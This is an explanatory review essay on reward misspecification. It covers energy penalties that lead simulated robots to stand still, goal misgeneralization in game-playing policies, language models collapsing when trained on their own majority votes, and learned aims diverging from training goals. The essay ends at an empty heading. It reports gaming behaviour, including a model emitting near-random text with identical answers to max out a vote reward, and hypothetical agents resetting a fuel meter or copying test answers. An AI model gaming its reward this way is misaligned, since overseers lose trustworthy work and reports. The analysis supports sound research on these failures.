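Engineers can calculate which policy a reward favours, but not whether training will produce it. Researchers have trained many simulated cars and walking robots with rewards that penalise energy use. Some of these machines stopped moving or never learned to move, while others learned a better gait. The outcome depended on the size of the penalty, the difficulty of the task and how soon the machine was rewarded for moving.

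### A car that rarely finds the flag

Continuous Mountain Car is a version of the valley problem that penalizes energy use instead of time. At each step the policy chooses an acceleration *a* between −1 and 1. The car earns 100 points for reaching a flag on the hilltop and loses 0.1*a*² points per step. An episode ends at the flag or after 1,000 steps.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, ran a standard learning algorithm called DDPG on this problem. DDPG relies on random noise to try anything new, and they tested two kinds of noise in 1,000 trials each. The algorithm reached the flag within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials with noise on the car's actions, and in 42% with noise on the parameters of the policy network.

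They also ran a search that ignored the reward. It drew a few policies at random, ran each for an episode and recorded what the car did, including how far it got and how much energy it used. It then picked arbitrary outcomes to aim for and slightly altered whichever earlier policy had come closest. The search reached the flag in fewer than 4,000 steps on average, and always in fewer than 50,000. It could reach the flag even in its opening phase, when the policies were essentially random.

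At full throttle the car loses only 0.1 points per step, so any trip that reaches the flag within the limit has a positive total and scores higher than parking. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Colas and colleagues used, a full-throttle trip beats standing still if it takes no more than 238 steps. But until the car first reaches the flag, the best return the algorithm has seen comes from hardly accelerating at all, which is why Colas and colleagues call the reward deceptive. The car has to reach the flag early enough in training for the 100 points to outweigh the tendency to stop accelerating.

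The experiment can't establish that the energy penalty caused the whole difference between DDPG and the search, because Colas and colleagues report no DDPG trials without the penalty. Without it, the reward would have been zero everywhere except at the flag, so DDPG would still have had nothing to learn from until it got there. The two methods also explore differently. A random policy that runs for a whole episode can happen to push the car consistently in the direction it is already rolling, which is how it gets out of the valley. Noise on individual actions is less likely to do that. Changing only the kind of noise nearly doubled the success rate, so poor exploration explains some of the failures.

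Poor exploration may not explain all of these failures. When Colas and colleagues started DDPG with the search's recorded experience, it did only slightly better than before and still worse than the search alone. That experience would normally have included runs that reached the flag. DDPG is also unstable and can lose a good policy after finding it. Separating these causes would require running the same algorithm with the same noise at several energy weights, including zero.

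Half-Cheetah allows a cleaner comparison. In this task, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors is rewarded at every step for its forward speed and penalized in proportion to the square of each motor command. Unlike the car in the valley, the runner gets some reward for any forward movement. Colas and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.1, and DDPG learned to run. But when Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large as in their own first test, standard algorithms that had learned the task no longer made progress.

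Running was probably still the best policy under the heavier effort penalty. The DDPG runners averaged about 3.6 points per step after subtracting the original penalty. If both groups started from a weight of 0.1, quadrupling it would reduce such a runner's reward by at most another 1.8 points per step, because each of the six commands lies between −1 and 1. The runner would still earn at least 1.8 points per step, while standing still earns zero. The heavier penalty therefore seems to have kept the algorithms from finding a policy that would have earned much more than standing still.

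### Robots that stop when told to run

In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated Go1, a small four-legged robot, to follow commanded speeds. At each step the robot could earn up to 1 point for matching the forward speed and up to half a point for turning at the right rate. It also earned an energy reward between 0 and 1, which was higher when it used less energy per unit of distance. They compared several weights for this energy reward.

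With a weight of zero on the energy term, the robot bounced on all four legs at every speed, and a weight of 0.5 had little effect. At 1.0, energy use per metre fell considerably, and a single policy walked at low speeds, trotted at medium speeds and trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground at high speeds. At 1.5, the robot stopped moving whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second.

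The same weight was therefore acceptable for an easy task and too high for a harder one, much as the delivery vehicle in the worked example made short trips but stayed in the depot for long ones. The shape of the speed reward helps explain this. A standing robot can lose at most 1 point for failing to match the forward speed, and it already loses nearly all of that when the command is 1 metre per second. Faster commands add little to this loss, but they make accurate running harder. At a weight of 1.0, a robot could gain at most 1 point on energy by standing still, which is no more than it can earn for matching the speed. At a weight of 1.5, it could gain up to 1.5 points.

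This shows only that standing still could earn more reward than walking. By the same formula, a robot that matched the commanded speed perfectly would do better by standing still only if walking used more than about 1,100 joules per metre, far more than similar robots need. Other parts of the training may have contributed. Liang and colleagues scaled the whole reward down for faults such as jerky movement, which a motionless robot avoids. They also widened the range of commanded speeds only when the robot's total reward was high enough, so it had practised the fast commands least.

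Liang and colleagues consider the weight fairly easy to choose because 1.0 worked in all their experiments, including some with a larger robot. But the next weight they report failed on the fastest commands, and testing only up to 1.5 metres per second would not have revealed the failure.

A different speed reward can penalize standing still more as the commanded speed rises. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), the A1, a 12-kilogram robot, lost 20 points per step for each metre per second of error in its forward speed and 0.04 points for each watt of mechanical power. It earned a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed for every step before it fell over.

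With this reward, standing still scores zero because the survival bonus offsets the penalty for not moving. Without the bonus, the robot could have reduced its total penalty by falling over and ending the episode. Walking at the target speed earns the bonus minus the energy penalty, so at any target speed it scores higher than standing still if the robot uses less than 500 joules per metre. The trained robots used about 31 joules per metre at 0.375 metres per second, 41 at 0.9 and 91 at 1.5, assuming the reported energy figures are in joules. At the fastest speed, walking would still have scored higher than standing still with an energy penalty five times as large.

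Even with this margin, the robot learned to stand still first. About 500 rounds into a training run of 15,000, it was standing with very little energy use, and it began to walk only later. A robot that stops moving early in training is therefore not necessarily stuck. Unlike the car in the valley, this robot could reduce its penalty at once by shuffling forwards a little. Fu and colleagues also kept a minimum amount of randomness in its actions throughout training.

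### Better walking on less energy

Once the A1 began to walk, the energy penalty worked as designers usually intend. Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the three speeds, and the robot learned to walk at the lowest, trot at the middle and bounce at the highest. The physical robot showed the same gaits. Policies trained without the penalty tapped their feet rapidly, which could have burned out real motors. At the lowest speed, the trained robot used about a third as much energy per metre as a conventional controller with a preset gait, but at the highest speed the two were almost equal.

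The energy penalty alone wasn't enough to produce stable, efficient gaits. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on perfectly flat ground, all ten attempts produced unstable gaits, so they used slightly uneven ground instead. When they trained one policy on randomly chosen speeds, the robot learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. To get a single policy that changed gait smoothly, they first trained it to imitate the three separate policies for walking, trotting and bouncing.

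*LoComposition* compares a Go2 robot trained with and without a penalty for energy use. Across twelve training runs of each version, the penalty reduced the cost of transport on flat ground from 1.18 to 0.28, and the robot switched from bounding to trotting. It also made the robot less able to handle difficult ground. The average terrain level the robot reached on a simulated course fell from 3.72 to 3.11. The course has ten grades of stairs, slopes and obstacles, and the robot moves up a level after crossing more than half of a section and down a level if it covers less than half the commanded distance.

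The robot could sense the shape of the ground ahead and used that information to save energy selectively, lifting its feet about 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 centimetres on uneven ground. A version without terrain sensing reached a level of only about 1.4 and held one front leg out to feel for obstacles. The missing sensors explain the low level, rather than the energy penalty discouraging the robot from lifting its feet, because a version with neither terrain sensing nor an energy penalty did no better.

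The researchers also varied the energy weight. Each increase lowered the cost of transport, while the terrain level declined gradually. The robot learned to walk at every weight they tried, and they chose 0.008 as the largest that still let it cross rough terrain well. Their tests therefore show a gradual trade-off but don't identify the weight at which the robot would stop walking.

We can estimate that weight for flat ground. Suppose the robot weighs 15 kilograms and is commanded to move at 1 metre per second. Before the energy penalty, matching that speed earns it about 0.98 points more per step than standing still. At the reported costs of transport, bounding takes about 174 watts and trotting about 41. With the chosen weight of 0.008, the energy penalty is about 1.39 points per step for bounding and 0.33 for trotting. Trotting therefore scores higher than standing still, but bounding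 scores lower, so a robot that could only bound would do best to stop. Trotting would no longer score higher than standing still at a weight of about 0.024, three times the chosen value, and probably at a lower weight on rough ground.

The trials on a physical robot reversed the ranking from the simulated course:

| Course | Successes without energy charge | Successes with energy charge |
|---|---|---|
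| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 12% upward ramp and 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm obstacles and 25% downward ramp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Five attempts per course is a small sample, but a further simulation test suggests why the bounding robot did worse. It spent about a quarter of its time with no feet on the ground, which left little room for timing errors. When the researchers delayed its actions by 20 milliseconds, its average speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the trotting robot's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. The simulated terrain level was an imperfect proxy for crossing real obstacles, and the energy penalty happened to favour a gait that handled them better.

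An energy penalty can also be safe because it is too small to matter. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to control a simulated person with an artificial leg. The controller earned 10 points per step, minus the squared errors in its velocity and 0.001 times the sum of the squared activations of 19 muscles. Using every muscle fully would subtract 0.019 points per step, while standing still under a command to walk at 1.25 metres per second would subtract about 1.56, so the controller had no incentive to stop. But such a weak penalty also gave controllers little reason to prefer an economical gait. In early tests, the winning team found that walking sideways, bumping along and dragging a leg all earned nearly the same reward.

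### More capable agents

The runner with the quadrupled effort penalty probably had a reward that favoured running, so a better training method could help it. But when the reward favours the wrong behaviour, better training can make the result worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt investigated this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by training agents on faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, a video game and blood-sugar control.

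Some of these rewards gave the designer's goals the wrong weights. In the traffic example, the designer wants short journeys and gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions, but gives gentle acceleration too little weight. This error is the opposite of an oversized fuel term, and it produces cars that hurry and waste fuel. The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing their network size, action precision, observation quality and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one.

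Sometimes the behaviour changed abruptly as capability increased. One traffic reward used average speed in place of journey time, the same proxy that led the driverless cars in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation to block the on-ramps. The controlled car merged onto the motorway as intended when its neural network was small, but stopped on the ramp when the network was larger.

This reward contained no fuel term, but the more capable agents, and only those, still left the car parked. Engineers who test a fuel weight on a small network might therefore see a vehicle that drives normally, then find that a larger network trained on the same reward stays in the depot. The small network may drive normally only because training hasn't yet found the parked policy.

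### Rewards written by language models

Some developers now use language models to write rewards. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave several AI systems plain-language descriptions of robot tasks. Each system had to write the whole training set-up, including what the robot observes, how it is rewarded and when an episode ends. Each system did this ten times for each of five tasks.

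Code that ran without errors often failed to train the robot to do its task. Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote code that ran in nine of ten attempts to make a simulated four-legged robot called Ant run forwards, but none of the resulting policies succeeded. The results were the same for a humanoid robot and for an arm that had to lift an object. Codex, using GPT-5.2, succeeded in four of ten attempts with Ant, one with the humanoid and none with the arm.

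Je-Gal and colleagues inspected some of the failed rewards and found several kinds of faults, including auxiliary terms that obscured the task. One Ant reward started with twice the product of forward speed, a score for facing the right way and a score for staying upright. It then added bonuses of up to 0.8 points for being upright, 0.5 for facing the right way and 0.4 for keeping the body at the right height. It also subtracted various penalties, including 5 points for ending the episode early.

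Suppose each of those scores has a maximum of 1. An Ant that stands still in the right posture earns 1.7 points per step. If it runs at 1 metre per second but scores only 0.5 each for direction and being upright, it earns 0.5 points for speed and 1.05 for posture, a total of 1.55 before any penalties. A beginner that runs clumsily would therefore earn more by standing still, although a skilled runner would earn up to 3.7. In a similar reward for the humanoid, standing still could earn 2.3 points per step, and falling, which ended the episode early, lost it 8 points.

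Most of these terms concern posture and stability, although the set-ups also penalized some joint movement. The example still applies to fuel terms, because standing still earns a reliable reward while the first attempts at running don't. But Je-Gal and colleagues picked the cases by inspection and didn't retrain without the auxiliary terms, so those terms may not have caused each failure. Other rewards they inspected had different faults, such as a mix-up between the robot's own forward direction and a fixed direction in the simulator.

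Je-Gal and colleagues' own system uses a series of language-model agents to settle the objective, variables and constraints before another agent writes the reward. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts with Ant and four of ten with the humanoid. In its successful humanoid design, the reward counted forward speed directly instead of first multiplying it by posture scores. Je-Gal and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to badly balanced weights. A language model can therefore include the right terms and still weight them badly, the error that Pan and colleagues described.

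### How well the remedies work

Designers have tried several ways to keep an energy penalty from replacing the intended goal. The effect of each remedy is often unclear, because researchers seldom remove it while keeping everything else the same.

Raising the energy weight gradually is a natural way to keep a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk from settling on standing still. *LoComposition* raises the weight steadily from zero over the first 12,000 rounds of training. By the earlier estimate, bounding at 1 metre per second becomes worse than standing still after about 8,500 rounds. The robot therefore has thousands of rounds to learn to move and find a gait that uses less energy before standing still would bring more reward than its current gait. But *LoComposition* doesn't compare this schedule with using the full weight from the start. Fu and colleagues used a fixed weight, and their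 robot still got past its standing phase. A gradual increase also can't help if the final weight is too high for even the best gait to beat standing still.

Faster movement uses more power, so an energy penalty weighted for a slow robot can be too severe for a fast one. Dividing energy by distance solves this problem. Liang and colleagues found that training with a penalty on power alone was unstable across different speeds, so they divided by distance and got one policy that changed the robot's gait as it sped up. The *LoComposition* robot trots at every speed, which the researchers suggest may be because its penalty isn't divided by distance.

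Liang and colleagues divided energy use by distance traveled, but their robot still stopped moving when the energy term had a weight of 1.5. A robot that barely moves its joints can use very little energy even relative to the tiny distance it drifts, so the ratio doesn't reliably penalize standing still.

A hard constraint penalizes only what exceeds a limit, rather than every unit. *LoComposition* limits joint torque, speed and acceleration, as well as body tilt and sudden changes in action. If the robot exceeds a limit during training, the algorithm treats the episode as having up to a 25% chance of ending at that step, depending on the size of the excess. This lowers the credit for that step and all later steps.

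The researchers trained a robot with the energy charge but without these limits. It exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and exceeded its worst-kept limit in about 53% of steps. Its cost of transport was 1.53, higher than that of the robot with limits and no energy charge, so an energy charge alone didn't guarantee low energy use. The researchers also replaced the limits with ordinary penalties at three weights. Only one weight produced a stable trot, and that robot exceeded its worst-kept limit in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.5% with the limits in place.

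This is good evidence for using constraints to protect the hardware, although the penalty version had only three training runs per weight. It doesn't show that constraints prevent parking, since a robot standing still stays within all of these limits. Huang and colleagues' energy budget addresses the fuel term more directly, because it reduces the incentive to save energy once the robot is within budget.

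A penalty for stalling discourages the unwanted behaviour directly. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, the robot loses points whenever it moves at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target, so waiting until the last moment lowers its score. But the penalty ignores direction, so a robot could avoid it by pacing back and forth. The incentive to go to the target comes from the reward for being there at the end.

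How designers measure energy also affects how strongly the reward favors standing still. Fu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues and *LoComposition* all use mechanical power, which is joint torque multiplied by joint speed. This is zero for a motionless robot, even though its motors draw current to hold it up. *Advanced Skills* penalizes squared torque, which is proportional to the heat lost in the motors. Standing is then penalized too, as it was for the refrigerated van, though *Advanced Skills* notes that the penalties are larger when the robot walks.

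In *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a second learning program adjusts the weights of the auxiliary reward terms during training and is rewarded when the robot does better at its main task. Simulated off-road vehicles trained this way reached their target in about 77% of trials, compared with 34% for vehicles trained with weights fixed by experts and 12% for those trained with weights that changed at random. On a course built from rocks, a small physical vehicle trained this way succeeded in all five attempts, while the version trained with expert weights succeeded in two.

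The advantage was much smaller when robots navigated narrow spaces, about 2 percentage points, which is similar to the variation between results. None of the experiments included a fuel term. The auxiliary terms for the off-road vehicle covered progress, speed, stalling and tilt. During training, the program raised the weight of the stalling penalty from about 0.53 to 0.65 and lowered the reward for progress. The best balance of weights evidently changed as the vehicle's driving improved, so a fuel weight that works well late in training may not work well early on.

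Gupta and colleagues tested a method that learns the weights of reward terms, including a penalty for effort. It trains a policy on a combination of the main and auxiliary rewards, measures how well that policy does on the main reward alone, and adjusts the combination accordingly. It can reduce the weight of a harmful term to zero. With the quadrupled effort penalty in Half-Cheetah, only the two versions of this method made progress.

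They also tested a deliberately harmful auxiliary reward in CartPole, a task in which the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart. Simply adding a bonus for copying a bad policy gave an average score of about 9 out of 500, while learning how to combine the rewards gave about 476. When the bonus favoured a good policy instead, the learned combination scored only slightly lower than simple addition, at 487 compared with 499.

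Both methods need a reliable measure of the main task. Gupta and colleagues used forward movement for the runner, and Wang and colleagues used arrival at the target for the off-road vehicle. If the delivery company can no longer measure arrivals, it cannot use either method to find out whether a change in the fuel weight has improved deliveries or stopped them.

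## Experiments that take the goal signal away

A delivery company that has lost its record of arrivals can stop training its policy, or it can keep training on whatever it can still measure. Researchers have studied both situations. In some experiments, they stop training and test the policy in conditions where the goal and a proxy no longer coincide. In others, mostly with language models, they continue training on a proxy alone.

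### Trained policies in new conditions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a trained policy can keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The experiments used simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else affects the score. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

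The coin still had some influence on the policy, which missed it less often than would a character that couldn't see the coin and only ran into it by accident. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, and moving it more often helped further.

In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the top right-hand corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mice kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably predicted the cheese's location in training. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the policy went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had never separated colour from shape, so neither choice was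 clearly a mistake.

The keys-and-chests game is the closest of these experiments to a fuel problem because keys, like fuel, are useful only for reaching the goal. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to take every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the policy still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, much as a delivery vehicle with this habit would stop at every fuel pump on the way to a customer. Sometimes the policy spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

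The rewards in these games were correct, and the policies learned proxies from regularities in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn proxies that are simpler than the goal or that give more frequent feedback. Fuel use gives frequent feedback because it changes at nearly every step, but none of these games penalized it.

The researchers also examined the CoinRun system's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the two had learned different proxies. An engineer who finds an estimate of fuel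 use inside a network therefore can't assume that the policy acts on it.

Even a policy that receives its past rewards as inputs may not correct itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such a policy, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always used a wrong order, the policy kept following it despite repeated negative rewards. Similarly, reconnecting the delivery confirmations to a trained driving policy might not change its behaviour.

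In another example, a policy earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but earned no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the policy kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free periods, fixed the problem.

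### How much variety training needs

The 2% of levels that made such a difference in CoinRun can be too few or more than necessary in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built grid versions of the maze and keys-and-chests games and varied the share of training levels in which following the proxy reduces reward. In two of the games, standard training kept producing policies that followed the proxy until that share reached about 10%. In a third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

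They also prove that including a small share of training towns where the lowest-fuel road doesn't lead to the customer may not help. Suppose that road leads to the customer in 99 of 100 training towns. A policy that always follows it loses at most 1% of the possible return. If training can stop at any policy within 2% of the best return, it could stop at this one. The policy would then fail every time in a region where the lowest-fuel road always leads elsewhere. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy, not that it will.

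Their remedy uses regret, the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best return possible there. A second program searches for levels with high regret, and the policy trains on those. If the policy follows a proxy, the levels where the proxy fails have high regret, so the policy trains on them more often. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the proxy from the goal. A version that calculated the best possible return exactly, and could edit levels, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. When the same version had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than standard training in keys and chests.

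This method needs a reliable reward for the true goal on the levels it selects, so the delivery company would have to use the method before losing the record of arrivals.

A policy's behaviour can also depend on earlier stages of its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 policies to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. The researchers then tested each policy in new mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects. The policies' choices were fairly consistent. By giving each object a single score, the researchers could predict which object a policy would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

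Preferences for features of the first object survived the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If driving policies behave similarly, a vehicle may keep some tendency to head for customers' doors after the reward for doing so has changed. But each policy in the experiment came from a single training run, and all used the same kind of network and algorithm.

### Language models that mark their own answers

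When developers train a language model on mathematics problems, they usually reward it for final answers that match an answer key. Several groups have tried removing the key and rewarding a proxy for correctness instead. In majority-vote training, the model answers each problem many times and earns a reward for every answer that agrees with the most common one. In confidence training, the reward depends on how much more probability the model assigns to its own words than to the alternatives.

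Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using majority votes among 32 answers instead of an answer key. On two sets of training problems, accuracy on separate tests rose about as high as it did with an answer key. On a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept improving the model beyond that point. Training for longer on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

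At the collapse, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model's behaviour diverged sharply from the original's. It now produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, because all 32 answers agree. The model satisfies the proxy without doing any of the task, as an agent does when it parks to avoid a fuel charge.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tuned each method separately, and nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

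How the model failed depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the answers became very short. This probability is the product of one number for each word or word fragment, and each number is at most one, so a longer answer can lower the probability but never raise it. The reward therefore implicitly penalized length. Rewards that averaged the model's certainty over the answer led to repetition instead, because repeated text is easy to predict.

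In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found lasting gains from majority voting only in a model with extra mathematical pretraining. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty, a measure of confidence, led to collapse in every setting they tried. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found self-certainty to be one of the slowest rewards to fail, with no collapse during the first pass through their data, so the proxy alone doesn't determine how long the gains last.

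### Why accuracy rises and what predicts the collapse

He and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by how majority voting affects the model's answers to a single problem. Each update makes the most common answer more common. If that answer starts at 40% of the model's responses and each round of training doubles its odds, its share rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. This makes the model more reliable when the answer is right, but consistently wrong when it isn't.

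In one experiment, a model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

On this account, a model that starts with better knowledge should last longer before collapsing. Researchers tested seven models with settings that bring the collapse forward, and counted the steps until the accuracy of the vote-based reward fell below 1%. This took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. The vote-based reward can be computed without an answer key, but measuring its accuracy would seem to require one.

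A model trained on its own majority votes can improve even on problems where its most common answer is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that all problems change the same parameters. In their measurements, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a problem came from the rest of the batch, and less than 1% came from that problem's own reward. Wrong votes therefore do lasting damage only if their errors push the model in a shared direction. In five models, the errors were almost unrelated to one another and largely cancelled out, and the updates from majority voting pointed, on average, in the same direction as those from the answer key.

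They then introduced errors on purpose. Reversing the rewards of a random 20% of answers left the average direction unchanged. But when they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, the agreement with the answer key fell to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the agreement was −0.13. With a reward based only on the length of the answer, it was −0.42.

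Fuel charges seem to resemble the length rule more than majority voting. They conflict with the goal systematically, so their errors would add up across trips instead of cancelling, and adding more customers to the training data wouldn't help.

Wilson and colleagues followed the training for only about 20 steps, so their results don't rule out a collapse hundreds of steps later. By step 20, majority-vote training already lagged behind training with the answer key. On a standard set of 500 problems, the majority answer out of 64 was right 75% of the time before training, 77% after majority-vote training and 85% after training with the answer key. The errors also accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would have.

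The number of problems also made a large difference. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Sets of 32 and 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions. The researchers think a model trained on few problems memorises the answers without changing its general behaviour much. Training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong even improved scores on other tests. A small training set probably wouldn't protect a driving policy this way, since a vehicle can learn to stay parked on a single route.

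According to Rahman and colleagues, a good predictor of how much majority voting improves a model is whether the model's reasoning supports its final answers, as judged by another language model. The variety of a model's answers was a poor predictor, because Llama models gave more varied answers than Qwen models but improved less. The researchers then trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, and majority voting then improved it substantially. When they used the same mathematical text but gave only final solutions to the problems, majority voting did not improve the model substantially. This is better evidence than the comparison between model families, which differ in many other ways.

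Variety in a given model's answers can still matter. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compared standard majority voting with a method that keeps the model's answers varied. Under the standard method, the vote's accuracy on competition problems rose early and then levelled off. With more varied answers, it kept rising and settled at a higher level. Varied answers give later votes more candidates to choose from, which helps only if some of them are good.

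Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when accuracy on them peaks. For the delivery company, this would again mean checking some actual deliveries.

### How a learned aim can fit the training goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways a policy can earn a high reward in training while pursuing some other aim. It covers policies that themselves search for actions that serve some aim.

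Sometimes the policy achieves the training goal as a side effect of pursuing its own aim. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well in training. But if it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. Similarly, the vehicle that followed the lowest-fuel road to a quarry made its deliveries in training as a side effect of following that road.

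In other cases, achieving the training goal is a means to the policy's own aim. Another of their robots aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and in training the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor. If it later finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead. The refrigerated van from the worked example could similarly aim to save fuel. If it burns fuel whenever it waits with a parcel on board, delivering the parcel saves fuel. A van that could switch off the refrigerator would use less fuel by doing that instead, and the parcel might stay in the van and spoil.

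If training has ended, losing the delivery signal does not by itself change how either vehicle behaves. The road-following vehicle fails when the road no longer leads to the customer, even if the ways to save fuel are the same, so engineers who suspect this problem should test new towns. The van fails when an alternative that uses less fuel than delivery appears, even if every road still leads where it used to. Engineers who suspect this problem should look for new ways to save fuel.

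If training continues on fuel alone, the van's aim already matches the remaining reward. It could keep making deliveries for a long time, until it discovers the refrigerator switch during training. If parking burns no fuel, the road-following vehicle already has an option that uses less, so further training would immediately work against its existing behaviour. These predictions come from the definitions. Langosco and colleagues say their own experiments don't show whether the policies were searching for actions at all.

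### Is saving fuel the policy's goal?

Suppose the vehicle now stays in the depot. Researchers disagree about what it means to say that the vehicle's goal is to save fuel.

Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour. They ask whether a policy's path is more probable if it is heading for one of a list of possible goals or if it is following a fixed rule that links situations to actions. In a small grid where any square could be the goal, they tested a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that this policy was goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation depends on the list of goals and rules, and on how likely each one seems beforehand, so it quickly becomes impractical outside small grids.

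Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the policy does well at that goal without further tuning, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the policy could also still do the intended task, for example after a little extra training.

These definitions can classify the parked vehicle differently. No policy burns less fuel than staying parked, so the behaviour is consistent with a goal of saving fuel. But a fixed rule never to press the accelerator predicts it just as well, so the vehicle may not count as having a goal under the probability test. Parking is therefore weak evidence that a policy pursues fuel saving.

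Another view is that reward shapes a policy's habits rather than being something the policy pursues. When an action leads to reward, training strengthens whatever in the network produced that action. A fuel penalty might therefore teach a vehicle to accelerate gently and brake early, even if nothing in the network represents fuel. The policy that kept following the wrong partner fits this view well, since it did so even though it received its falling rewards as an input.

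Critics accept that running a trained policy doesn't necessarily maximise reward, but they think the general claim goes too far. They argue that developers choose training methods because they produce high rewards, so better methods may produce policies that act increasingly as if reward were their goal. A system that understood its own training might also seek a high score for some other reason, as a prisoner whose release depended on a test might copy the answers without caring about the mark. Some critics doubt that present systems have goals or values in any meaningful sense. The experiments on coins and cheese can't settle these arguments about what future training could produce.

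The question is easier to answer for a planner that ranks routes by fuel use, because it is designed to minimise fuel. For a trained network, engineers would need to test it in conditions where a driving habit, an aim to save fuel and an aim to raise the recorded reward lead to different actions.

| Change in conditions | Habit of gentle driving | Aim to save fuel | Aim to raise the recorded reward |
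|---|---|---|---|
| A new engine burns less when driven briskly | Drives gently | Drives briskly | Drives briskly |
| A parked vehicle's engine is idling, and the policy can switch it off | Leaves it running | Switches it off | Switches it off if the charge includes idling |
| The policy can reset the fuel meter without saving fuel | Leaves the meter alone | Leaves the meter alone | Resets the meter |

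The policy would need the fuel reading as an input and some experience of how its actions affect that reading. Otherwise, it might drive the new engine gently only because it has no information about how the engine works. Engineers could check this by briefly retraining a copy to drive the new engine economically. If the copy learns almost at once, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the original's behaviour.

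### The missing test

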